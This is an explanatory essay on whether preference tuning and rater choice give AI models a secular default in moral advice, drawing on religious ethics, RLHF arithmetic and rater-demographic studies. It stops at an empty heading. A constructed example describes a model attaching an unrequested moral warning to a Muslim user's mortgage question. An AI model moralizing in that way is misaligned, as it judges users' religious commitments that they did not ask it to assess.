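# Secular Defaults in AI Training and How Models Present Religious Moral Reasoning

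## What religious moral reasoning is and how models are trained to answer

People ask language models such as ChatGPT and Claude moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much they owe an ageing parent. For most of the world's population, religion affects the answer. A *secular default* is a model's tendency to answer moral questions without religious reasons when the user has neither asked for them nor asked to leave them out. Critics suspect that this tendency comes from the way companies tune their models, using people's ratings and written rules about good answers. The raters or rule-writers may care less about religion than the public does, or may think it out of place in advice. This suspicion involves two claims that need separate evidence: that models have a secular default, and that tuning causes it. Even if models neglect religion, the cause could be the text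 they learned from before any rater saw an answer.

An early version of the worry came from inside AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values. In *The religion problem in AI alignment*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) wrote that the field had a "big blind spot". He was writing for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good on the evidence and supplies many alignment researchers. In a 2019 survey, 86% of them were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, while by Miller's count over 80% of humans are religious to some degree. He argued that if alignment means alignment with human values, much of it must concern religious ones. He also thought such values would be hard to learn from feedback, since a devout Christian or Muslim wants heaven above everything else and AI systems can get no feedback from the afterlife. Miller calls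 himself an atheist and put no more than 70% confidence in any of his arguments. His figures describe researchers and their friends, and he does not discuss raters, so the essay offers a reason to investigate. One reader replied with the opposite fear, that AI systems might align "blindly" with religious values and lock people into their current beliefs. By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how models treat religion. Axios, in *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), covered three studies from a group of universities that found models leaving religion out.

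### How often people ask about religion

OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week. Over the year to September 2026, 45% of them concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026). About 22 million requests a week were for help studying religious texts. Another 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

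Seventy million requests about religion are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives a mid-2025 figure that works out to about 17.5 billion messages a week, which would put religion at roughly 0.4%. This percentage is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the periods differ and a "request" may not be the same unit as a "message". It is consistent with findings from Barna, a firm that surveys American Christians, that practising believers use AI mostly for everyday tasks, with questions about scripture or spiritual guidance ranking much lower.

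Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people who ask about a religion may be learning about a faith they don't share. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter. This suggests that many of the people asking are observant, although school lessons and newspapers follow the same calendar.

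Manny Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how OpenAI recognises requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism. The same question arises with moral advice. If a Catholic asks whether to leave her husband and doesn't mention her church, OpenAI may well not count the request as religious, even though her religion bears on the answer. The 70 million could therefore leave out many conversations in which a secular default would affect the answer. None of the reported categories isolates moral questions, though OpenAI's researchers mention users who want to know "how their traditions approach particular questions". They also wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", which leaves the model to explain what a tradition teaches and why.

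### How religious ethics argues

Explaining religious moral reasoning is harder than looking up a rule. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) describes structured moral deliberation as common across religions, with believers reflecting on norms together and seeking guidance from clergy and other sources. The reasoning takes several forms, and people who use the same form, often with the same sacred text, still reach opposite conclusions.

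Much Christian argument starts from **scripture** and concerns what a passage covers. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells his hearers not to resist an evildoer and to turn the other cheek. Mennonites and Quakers have generally concluded that Christians may not fight in wars. Augustine, in the fifth century, held that the command governs a person's inner disposition rather than outward acts, so a soldier can fight a just war if he does so without hatred. Defenders of his view also cite Paul's remark that the ruler does not bear the sword in vain. Both sides accept the verse's authority but disagree about its scope and which other passages limit it.

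**Jewish law**, or halakha, works largely through cases. One discussion in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic debate, concerns a building that collapses on someone on the Sabbath. Rescuers may dig, because saving a life overrides the Sabbath, but the rabbis disagree about how much of the body they must uncover before concluding that the person is dead. One opinion is as far as the nostrils, to check for breath; another is as far as the heart. Rabbis now use this passage to argue about when organ donors on ventilators are dead. Israel's Chief Rabbinate accepted in 1986 that a person is dead when the brain stem dies, which ends independent breathing. Other leading authorities require the heart to stop, so they hold that a surgeon who removes a beating heart kills the donor. Rabbi Gilah Langner says in eNCA's *Virtual Jesus?* that halakha has many interpretations, and she seems to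 have disputes like this in mind.

Scholars of Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) draw on the Quran, reports of Muhammad's words and deeds, scholarly consensus, and analogy. In the textbook example of analogy, jurists reason that the Quran forbids wine because it intoxicates, and they extend the ban to all other intoxicants. Most schools forbid even a sip of an intoxicating drink, but early Hanafi jurists limited the strictest ban to grape wine and allowed some other fermented drinks in amounts too small to make anyone drunk.

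**Natural law**, which Catholics associate mainly with Thomas Aquinas, tries to derive moral norms from the purposes of human nature, using reason that believers and unbelievers share. Pope Paul VI argued in 1968 that sex in marriage both unites the couple and is open to new life, and that contraception wrongly separates the two. Most members of the commission that advised the papacy on contraception had wanted the teaching to change, and many Catholic theologians reply that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but not necessarily each sexual act. Natural law arguments can be made without mentioning God, so anyone who counts religious reasons in a model's answers has to decide whether to include them.

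**Hindu ethics** emphasizes dharma, the duty that goes with a person's role and stage of life. In the Bhagavad Gita, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight his own kinsmen, and the god Krishna answers that a warrior's duty is to fight, and to do it without attachment to the result. The Indian nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak read this as a call to action that could include force. Gandhi read the battlefield as a symbol of the human heart and drew non-violence from the same verses. **Buddhist ethics** puts more weight on intention and on how actions shape character, since greed, hatred and delusion harm the person who acts from them. Rules in the Pali canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, let monks eat meat unless they saw, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for them. In the Lankavatara Sutra, a Mahayana scripture, the Buddha condemns meat-eating as contrary to compassion.

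### One question, answered well and badly

The following case is constructed. A user writes that he is a Muslim living in Europe and asks whether his religion permits him to take an ordinary mortgage with interest. A faithful answer might run:

> Most contemporary Muslim jurists hold that bank interest is *riba*, which the Quran forbids, so they rule out an ordinary mortgage even when the terms are fair and the borrower can easily pay. They suggest contracts in which the bank buys the house and either resells it to you in instalments or leases it to you. A minority make an exception. In 1999 the European Council for Fatwa and Research, a body of Muslim scholars, ruled that Muslims in Europe may take a mortgage on a home to live in if they have no workable alternative, because pressing need can lift a prohibition. Scholars who reject that ruling say renting meets the need. Whether a mortgage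 is permissible for you depends largely on whose rulings you follow and what lenders near you offer.

The answer attributes every religious claim to someone. The model reports that jurists consider interest forbidden, without asserting that it is. If it had written "Interest is a sin, so do not sign", that would have been *endorsement*, the assertion of a religious claim as the model's own view.

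Now suppose the model replies that mortgages are legal throughout Europe, that a fixed rate suits a buyer who plans to stay, and that repayments should stay below a third of income. This is *omission*, which means leaving religion out of an answer where it is relevant. The omission is obvious here because the question was so direct. It would be much easier to miss if the same man mentioned that he is Muslim and asked only whether he should buy or rent, and people can reasonably disagree about whether religion is relevant to that question at all.

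An answer can *flatten* a religious tradition in two ways. It can present the tradition as uniform when its scholars are divided, as in "Islam forbids interest, so Muslims cannot have mortgages." It can also replace the tradition's own reasons with generic ones, as in "Islam discourages mortgages because debt is stressful and lenders exploit the poor." Some jurists do mention exploitation, but the majority ruling also covers a low-interest loan to a rich man, which the generic reasons don't explain. A short answer can still show the division among scholars, as in "Most jurists say no; some allow it for a home when there is no alternative."

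*Misstatement* is getting a ruling, source or argument wrong. For example, the European Council kept the prohibition on *riba* but allowed an exception for mortgage interest. A model would misstate this ruling if it wrote that the Council had declared mortgage interest not to be *riba*. A user may find this error harder to catch than an invented verse, because the practical result for him looks the same either way.

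Last, the model could give the faithful answer word for word and add, "Remember that rules like these can hold families back, and that you should not let religious authorities make your financial decisions." This is *moralizing*, which means attaching an unrequested moral correction or warning to an account of a religious view. A note that Islamic home finance sometimes costs more would be ordinary information. With the added sentence, however, the model judges the man's deference to scholars, which he had not asked it to assess.

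### From predicting text to pleasing raters

How a model comes to give one of these answers and not another depends on several stages of training.

A language model begins as a *base model*. Engineers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. A base model continues documents, so it might follow the mortgage question with a scholar's ruling, an angry forum thread, or five more questions, as if they were all from the same web page. Its training can give it the material for a good answer without making it produce one reliably. Engineers therefore usually train it next on sample conversations that people have written, after which it replies like an assistant.

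The tuned model then writes two or more *candidate answers* to the same prompt. A *rater*, someone the company or its contractor has paid or recruited, compares them and marks which is better, often following written instructions on what "better" means. Raters can choose only among these candidates, so if the model writes two versions of the answer about fixed rates, neither choice will favour the jurists.

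People are too slow to score all the answers that tuning requires, so engineers train a *reward model* on the raters' choices to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters picked. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the raters' choices directly. Companies also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematics. No program can check an answer to the mortgage question, so training for it relies heavily on judgements of quality.

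Raters work from *guidelines*, and companies also publish documents on how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into certain categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. The Model Spec says that broad goals cannot settle hard cases by themselves, so it includes specific rules to resolve conflicts between them. For example, the goal of being helpful would favor assisting a user who wants to hurt someone, while the goal of preventing harm would favor refusing.

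Written rules can also replace many of the human ratings. In *AI feedback*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 under the name constitutional AI, a model reads a written principle and two candidate answers and picks the one that fits the principle better. Engineers then train on those picks much as they would on a human rater's. A few sentences of text can decide an enormous number of comparisons, so their wording matters a good deal. Suppose the candidates are the faithful mortgage answer and the copy with the sentence about religious authorities added. The copy should lose if the principle favours the less preachy answer, but it might win if the principle favours the answer that better protects the user's independence.

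## Ways that training could produce a secular default

If a woman asks a model, without mentioning religion, whether to move her father into a care home, the model could discuss the cost, her siblings and her own exhaustion. A second possible answer covers the same ground, adds that many religious traditions treat the care of parents as a duty but disagree about when other people may take it over, and asks whether any of that matters to her. This section calls the first answer secular and the second religious, though the second only reports religious reasons. If a model nearly always gives the secular answer, the cause could be the text it learned from, the raters, the answers the raters had to choose from, the instructions the raters followed, or rules that the developer applied to the model directly. Several of these causes could operate together, but their remedies differ. For example,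 hiring more raters who are religious won't help if they are never shown a religious answer.

### The text the model learned from

A base model's training text includes plenty of scripture, sermons and legal rulings, but the model may also have learned that questions about care homes usually get replies like those of advice columnists and forum regulars, which leave theology out. In that case, its continuations of the woman's question should omit religion about as often as the finished model's answers do. If the base model brings religion in much more often, something in the tuning removed it.

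Base models are hard to test with multiple-choice questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions in this format to three base models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, and each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. This pattern comes from the question format and is not evidence of the models' opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Value Drifts* by adding "Response:" to open questions, letting the base model write freely, and having another model classify the stance of what it wrote. A researcher could use the same method to count religious reasons.

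A secular default could also come from the sample conversations that turn a base model into an assistant, before any rater compares two answers. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on two different sets. Training on real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on synthetic task instructions left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. If religious content drops at this stage, the cause is how the conversations were written, often by other models. Liu and colleagues found that a small model trained on a larger model's answers to arithmetic problems and exam questions also picked up some of the larger model's opinions, most strongly when the researchers had tuned the larger model on a religious divide. A secular default could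 spread between companies in this way, so finding it in two models is weaker evidence that raters caused it in both than it seems.

### Who the raters are

How hard a less religious pool of raters would push a model toward secular answers depends on some arithmetic. Developers commonly turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form, where r is the reward, or score, of an answer:

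> P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Rafailov and colleagues also give the policy, meaning the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, that results when engineers tune against those rewards all the way to the optimum:

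> tuned probability of A ∝ reference probability of A × exp(r(A)/β)

The reference probability comes from the model before preference tuning, and β sets how strongly tuning penalizes drift from that model. Together, the two formulas imply that the odds of A over B after tuning equal the starting odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the raters' odds. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for one of their tuning methods, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power.

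In an invented example, religiously unaffiliated raters prefer the secular answer to the care-home question with probability 0.8, and affiliated raters with probability 0.4. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a public ratings collection in which about 57% of participants called themselves non-religious, agnostic or spiritual. A pool with that share of unaffiliated raters would choose the secular answer with probability 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.628, which gives a reward gap of 0.52. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, tuning with β = 0.1 would make the secular answer about 190 times as likely as the other.

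In this example, the model's answers depend almost entirely on the make-up of the rater pool. Pew Research Center (2025) estimates that 1.9 billion people, about 24% of humanity, had no religious affiliation in 2020. With the same share of unaffiliated raters, the probability falls to 0.496, and the tuned model gives the two answers at odds of about 46 to 54.

The numbers are made up, however, and the even result is close to an accident, since a pool with these preferences splits exactly in half when 25% of it is unaffiliated. Changing one assumption, the probability that an affiliated rater picks the secular answer, changes the outcome a great deal:

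| Affiliated raters pick the secular answer with probability | Tuned odds, 57% unaffiliated | Tuned odds, 24% unaffiliated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31 to 1 for secular | 25 to 1 for religious |
| 0.4 | 188 to 1 for secular | 1.2 to 1 for religious |
| 0.5 | about 1,250 to 1 for secular | 18 to 1 for secular |

In the last row, affiliated raters have no preference, and a pool that mirrors the world still produces a strongly secular model. If both groups preferred the secular answer with probability 0.6, the odds would be 58 to 1 whatever the pool's religious makeup, so ratings would cause the default and the raters' religion would play no part in it. This could happen if raters liked short answers, because an honest account of how several traditions argue takes more words.

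The strength of the penalty matters just as much. At β = 1, the 57% pool gives odds of only 1.7 to 1, the same as the raters' own split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, a model tuned on a 51% to 49% preference would always give the majority's answer. They also show that the reference model's leanings carry through. If the reference model gives the secular answer nine times in ten, a model tuned on the world-like pool still favours that answer by nearly 8 to 1, so representative raters can preserve a default that came from the text. At β = 0.1, though, raters who preferred the religious answer only 55.5% of the time would cancel that nine-to-one lean.

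Real training stops short of the optimum, so odds of 190 to 1 are unlikely in practice. Liu and colleagues varied the mix of evangelical Protestants' and other Americans' survey answers in the tuning data. On questions the data covered, tuning enlarged the imbalance by an average of 12 to 14 percentage points, where the largest average their measure allowed was 25. They counted the questions on which a model sided with each group, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact size given by the formula.

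Attributing a secular default to the raters' religion would require evidence that rater pools are less religious than the people who use the models, that religious and non-religious raters choose differently between the same answers, and that training on their separate choices produces different models. Finding no difference in their choices would be enough to rule out this explanation. Researchers can also inspect reward models directly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 American demographic groups. Some reward models matched people's opinions better than others did, but they ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups were Southerners and people with less formal education, which would be surprising if secular graduates had determined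 the scores. This casts some doubt on the idea that secular raters produce a secular default, but only some, because region and education are rough proxies for religion and some religious groups ranked low.

### How a religious pool could still favour the secular answer

Training can produce a secular default even when every rater is religious and prefers a religious answer. Suppose equal numbers of Christian, Muslim and Hindu raters compare four answers to the care-home question, one from each tradition and one secular. Each rater ranks her own tradition's answer first and the secular answer second, and has no preference between the other two. The secular answer then beats each religious answer in two-thirds of comparisons. At β = 0.1, if all four answers were equally likely before tuning, the tuned model is 1,024 times as likely to give the secular answer as any one of the religious answers.

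This follows from the voting rule implicit in the method. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Critics of this rule have long complained that it favours bland options over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Many developers also reduce several raters' votes to a single majority verdict before training, which discards more of the disagreement. In the earlier example, panels of five would turn a 62.8% preference for the secular answer into about 73%.

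González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that balanced output doesn't require balanced raters, because it can emerge from many people who each hold a clear position. That is plausible if the raters discuss their views with each other. But when each answer gets a single reward, the three one-sided groups above end up with their shared second choice, the secular answer, and it is debatable whether that counts as balance. A fifth answer that set out all three traditions might well have scored higher than the secular one if the model had written it.

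If the default arises this way, it should weaken sharply when the user names her religion, because Christian and Muslim raters can agree that the Hindu answer serves a Hindu user better.

### The answers raters choose from

If every candidate answer is secular, raters cannot express a preference for a religious one, whether they are imams or atheists. The formula for the tuned policy has the same consequence. Xiao and colleagues point out that an answer with a reference probability of zero still has a probability of zero after tuning, whatever reward the raters would have given it.

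Language models seldom give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer that a model would write once in 100,000 attempts will almost never appear among two or four candidates, so raters rarely get the chance to reward it. Methods that skip the reward model have a related weakness. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the reward they imply is undefined for answers the reference model never gives and unreliable for answers it gives rarely. A reward model, however, generalises across questions, so raters who reward religious reasons in answers about fasting might also raise the score of a religious answer about care homes that none of them saw. Raters would have no influence at all only if the candidates were secular throughout the training data.

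Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of an answer to the candidates can also shift the learned rewards, even if no rater changes her mind. Models tend to produce the same advice in several phrasings, and five paraphrases of "talk to your siblings first" next to one religious answer may yield different rewards than one of each.

A direct test would give the same raters a wider choice of answers, including religious ones. If they often chose the religious answers, the shortage of such answers had been limiting their choices. If they regularly saw religious answers and rejected them, the cause must be the raters or their instructions. Bhatia and colleagues did something similar with political topics. In ordinary preference data, the chosen and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values, and tuning on them usually changed the model's values little. The same kind of tuning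 did change the model's values when the researchers built pairs of answers that took clearly different positions.

### What raters are told, and what their ratings are for

Raters may choose secular answers because of their instructions, with little influence from their own taste. A devout Catholic could reasonably choose the secular answer when asked which would suit the widest range of users, but might choose the religious one when asked which a wise friend would give. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same pairs of answers under both instructions. If religious and non-religious raters agree under a company's guidelines but disagree when asked which answer they like, the guidelines are producing the default and the make-up of the rater pool matters little. If the wording makes no difference, the guidelines don't explain the default.

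Surveys of raters are harder to interpret because companies can screen raters for agreement with their researchers. When OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its criteria included agreement with the researchers' judgements, with a soft cutoff of 75%. A company that screens this way could recruit people of every faith but keep only those whose ratings match its staff's.

Whether that is a fault depends on what role the ratings are meant to play. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. Under *evidence*, raters supply information the designers lack, about facts or about what a community believes and wants. Under *authority*, raters have the right to decide how the system behaves because they represent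 the wider public, as a sort of "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the company even when it disagrees.

Raters who serve as an authority must be representative, since representing people is their only claim to authority. Raters who provide evidence about a community's preferences normally need to be representative too, although Coyne allows that a few unusually perceptive people might be enough. Raters who provide evidence about facts need expertise, and when the question is who gets hurt, the pool may also need to be diverse, because the people affected often notice harms that outsiders miss. Raters who serve as an extension of the developer's own judgment don't need to be representative at all. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that they were "aligning to our preferences", and by that standard a pool that thinks like OpenAI's staff is working as intended, though one can still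 object to the standard.

A single answer about religion can raise questions of each kind. If it says that the European Council for Fatwa and Research allowed some mortgages in 1999, that is a factual claim, and a scholar of Islamic law should check it regardless of what share of the world is Muslim. Whether its description of the ruling offends Muslims is a question about a community's views. Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether a model should raise religion with a woman who hasn't mentioned it, and Coyne thinks extension or authority can be appropriate for such questions but evidence cannot. He recommends separate rating procedures for separate qualities. That would avoid the common problem of a company telling raters to judge whether answers are "helpful" or "harmless" without saying whose standard applies.

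Even a representative pool of people would give small religions little influence. A pool of 1,500 that mirrored the world's population would include about three Jews, who could hardly affect a majority vote on a question of halakha and might not know the answer either. Coyne notes that minority groups may deserve more influence than their numbers would give them, which is an argument for diversity over strict proportion.

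### Rules applied to the model

Developers can also shape answers without asking raters, by writing a principle for AI feedback or placing standing instructions ahead of every conversation. Even a fair-sounding rule that doesn't mention religion can make answers more secular. For example, a model that strictly followed "Do not make assumptions about the user's background" would have to cut the religious paragraph from the care-home answer, or at least wait for the woman to mention religion first.

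The clearest evidence that a written rule produces a secular default would come from training the same model with and without the rule. A sudden change in behaviour when a company rewrites its published document would also support this explanation, if nothing else changed at the time. Differences between companies with different documents are weaker evidence, because their training text and raters differ too. An equally large default in a model whose developer used no such rule would count against this explanation, unless the developer had trained it on the answers of a model that did have one.

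In training with AI feedback, the effects of the written principles are hard to separate from the effects of the model's training text. In Coyne's analysis, designers extend their own judgement when they choose the principles, but the model that applies them relies on its training text for the meaning of a word like "harmful". A neutral principle could therefore lead the model to prefer secular answers if that text associates religious advice with harm or pressure. Researchers could test this by giving religious and non-religious readers the same principle and the same pairs of answers. If both groups choose the religious answer where the model rejects it, the bias lies in how the model applies the principle. If both groups also reject it, the principle itself is the more likely cause.

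## Who the raters are and whether their religion changes their ratings

There is little public evidence on whether raters are less religious than users, or whether their religion affects which answers they choose. Some of the evidence doesn't fit the common assumption that raters are secular Westerners.

### The people who rated InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to rate answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a voluntary, anonymous survey of these raters, which 19 answered. The questions covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education but not religion, although the researchers acknowledged that a rater's beliefs and cultural background might affect some judgements.

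Among the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. There was one respondent each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. These percentages fit a total of 18 respondents, so 22% means four people. Even if everyone who didn't answer the survey was American, Filipinos and Bangladeshis together made up about a fifth of the team.

Nationality is only a rough guide to religious belief. About nine in ten Bangladeshis are Muslim and about four in five Filipinos are Catholic, and going by national averages, perhaps two or three of the 18 would have no religion. But nearly 90% of the respondents had a degree, about three-quarters were under 35, and they worked online, mostly in English, so they may have been less devout than most people in their countries. The survey also doesn't show how many comparisons each person made, so a few prolific raters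 of any nationality could have supplied much of the data. Still, these figures don't easily support the simple claim that secular Westerners taught the model what a good answer looks like.

The way OpenAI selected the raters may matter more than where they came from, because it favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers. Applicants flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were sexual, violent, judgemental or political. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality. The soft cutoff of 75% agreement applied to both tasks. Applicants then wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, with a soft cutoff of six. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used these answers to get a varied team, because it could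 not legally hire by demographic criteria.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more (77% versus 73% of the time). The researchers also split the screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on.

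The screening probably did not produce a team with unusual tastes in general, but it could still have produced one with unusual views on moral questions. Only 1.1% of the prompts in the reward model's training set asked for a moral judgement, while nearly half of the prompts customers sent asked the model to generate text such as stories. Two groups of raters could therefore agree on most prompts and still disagree on moral questions, such as what a daughter owes her father.

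### What other companies reported

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* compares InstructGPT's raters with those in four other early projects, and their nationalities vary widely. For one Anthropic assistant, 28 people living in the United States supplied more than 80% of the feedback. All of the raters in a DeepMind project lived in the United Kingdom. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, 60% of the 21 raters who gave their details lived in the United States. DeepMind's raters best fit the picture of the secular Westerner, since more than a third of people in England and Wales reported no religion in the 2021 census, but even for them this is a guess based on where they lived.

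The comparison leaves out religion but includes sexual orientation, which three of the five projects had recorded. PRISM asked its own participants about religion, so it would presumably have included religion in the comparison if any of the five projects had published figures on it.

All five projects date from 2020 to 2022, so they cannot show who rates answers for a model released in 2026, or how many of its ratings come from people. Any claim about whether the raters behind current models are secular needs newer evidence.

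### A pool that recorded religion

PRISM, a research project led from Oxford, shows who takes part when researchers try hard to recruit a diverse pool of raters, though it is not a company's rater pool. In late 2023, 1,500 people described their religion in their own words, and most of them then talked with language models and scored the answers. The table compares their affiliations with those of a hypothetical pool of the same size that matches the religious make-up of the world in 2020, calculated from Pew's estimates.

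| Affiliation | PRISM | Pool that mirrors the world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 851 | about 360 |
| Christian | 487 | about 430 |
| Muslim | 31 | about 385 |
| Hindu | 5 | about 225 |
| Buddhist | 12 | about 60 |
| Jewish | 42 | about 3 |

The 851 are 762 people who called themselves non-religious, 71 agnostics and 18 who said they were spiritual. Their share of the pool is more than twice their share of the world's population, so the charge that raters are disproportionately secular holds here. But PRISM also slightly overrepresents Christians, and the missing believers are mostly Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. If religion affects ratings, a model tuned on this pool could handle Christian ethics tolerably and Hindu ethics badly, and calling the pool "secular" would hide that.

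The gaps come largely from recruitment. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only English speakers. They recruited samples of 300 in both the United States and the United Kingdom, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity but not on religion. Elsewhere, recruitment depended on where Prolific had workers. Only 19 participants were born in Indonesia, Pakistan, India or Bangladesh, the four countries with the largest Muslim populations, and none lived there. Sixty-one participants lived in Israel, which helps explain the number of Jewish participants.

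The figures probably understate how many participants were non-believers. Participants described their religion in 137 different ways, and the researchers generally counted anyone who mentioned a religion as belonging to it, even if the connection was only cultural. For example, an atheist who called himself Jewish would count as Jewish.

Online work may also attract less religious people within a single country. In 2015 the political scientist Andrew Lewis and colleagues reported that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were less religious than Americans in general. OpenAI's Bangladeshi contractors may therefore not have been as devout as other Bangladeshis.

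Two years after the original project, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries. Each talked with four models without knowing which was which. One model had extra tuning on the whole pool's ratings, and another had a component that adapted it to the participant's own earlier ratings. Participants preferred both to a version without the extra tuning, but they preferred the personalised model to the pooled one by only a small margin.

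If believers and non-believers wanted very different answers, the personalised model would probably have had a larger advantage. The evidence is weak, though. Participants had supplied an average of only about 49 scores each, which may be too few to learn from. The extra tuning also made both models' answers wordier, more flattering and more focused on building a relationship with the user, and people of any faith might rate such answers more highly.

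A follow-up with the same participants cannot fill the gaps in the original pool, which had only five Hindus. Simulated raters do not look like a safe way to fill them either. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in a copy of the experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own consistency would allow, and they were far more alike than the real participants. A company that asked a model to play 200 Hindu raters might get nearly the same ratings from all of them.

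### Whether belief changes the scores

People often score the same answer very differently. Three PRISM participants asked whether God exists, received the one-word answer "yes" from the same model, and scored it 71, 17 and 17 out of 100. PRISM contains 40 cases in which different participants rated the same answer to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one participant rated the same answer more than once, the gap averaged only 6 points, so careless use of the scale cannot explain most of the disagreement. The published example about God does not include the raters' religion, and three people would be too few to draw conclusions from even if it did.

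PRISM also simulated one group choosing a model for everyone. When samples of 100 American men chose, other participants tended to get a model they rated lower than the one a representative sample would have chosen. Samples of 100 white Americans chose models that did well on average but left non-white participants worse off. The make-up of a rater pool can therefore affect people outside it, though PRISM ran this simulation only for gender, ethnicity and age, not for religion.

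*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) did test whether religion affects ratings of harm. The researchers recruited 100 Americans on Prolific, who each read the same 150 requests to an AI assistant and rated from 0 to 100 how harmful a helpful and accurate reply would be. Most requests were deliberately borderline, such as one asking which objects appear most often in academic writing about self-harm. The researchers also asked how important religion was to each participant, recorded nine other demographic traits, and condensed a set of psychological tests into three broad factors.

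They then used lasso, a statistical method that drops predictors that add too little, to find which of the raters' traits predicted their ratings. It dropped the importance of religion to the rater. People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Together, the selected traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

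Religion did appear in a larger model that let the effect of each feature of a request vary with each participant trait. More religious participants reacted slightly more strongly to sexual content and to social harm, with coefficients of 0.020 and 0.018. The researchers standardized every variable, so the first coefficient means that a participant one standard deviation more religious than average, reading a request one standard deviation more sexual than average, rated it 0.020 standard deviations higher than religiosity and sexual content would separately predict. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be 0.6 of a point. With more than 800 possible pairings of a trait and a feature, a couple of effects this weak could easily be due to chance.

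Religious and non-religious raters may still have given different ratings. Participants who considered religion important were also more conservative (the correlation with liberal politics was −0.45), and one of the psychological factors combined respect for tradition, authority and purity. When predictors overlap like this, lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest. If devout participants gave higher ratings and were also more conservative, the model could attribute the whole difference to politics. That is reasonable for a psychologist who wants to know whether religion itself affects ratings. But a company that replaces secular raters with religious ones also changes the politics of its pool, so it needs to know the total difference between the two groups.

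Participants did seem to have their own consistent standards of harm. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a participant's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when they showed it the group's average ratings instead. But the traits that researchers usually record, including religion, are weak predictors of these personal standards.

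### A study that did find a difference

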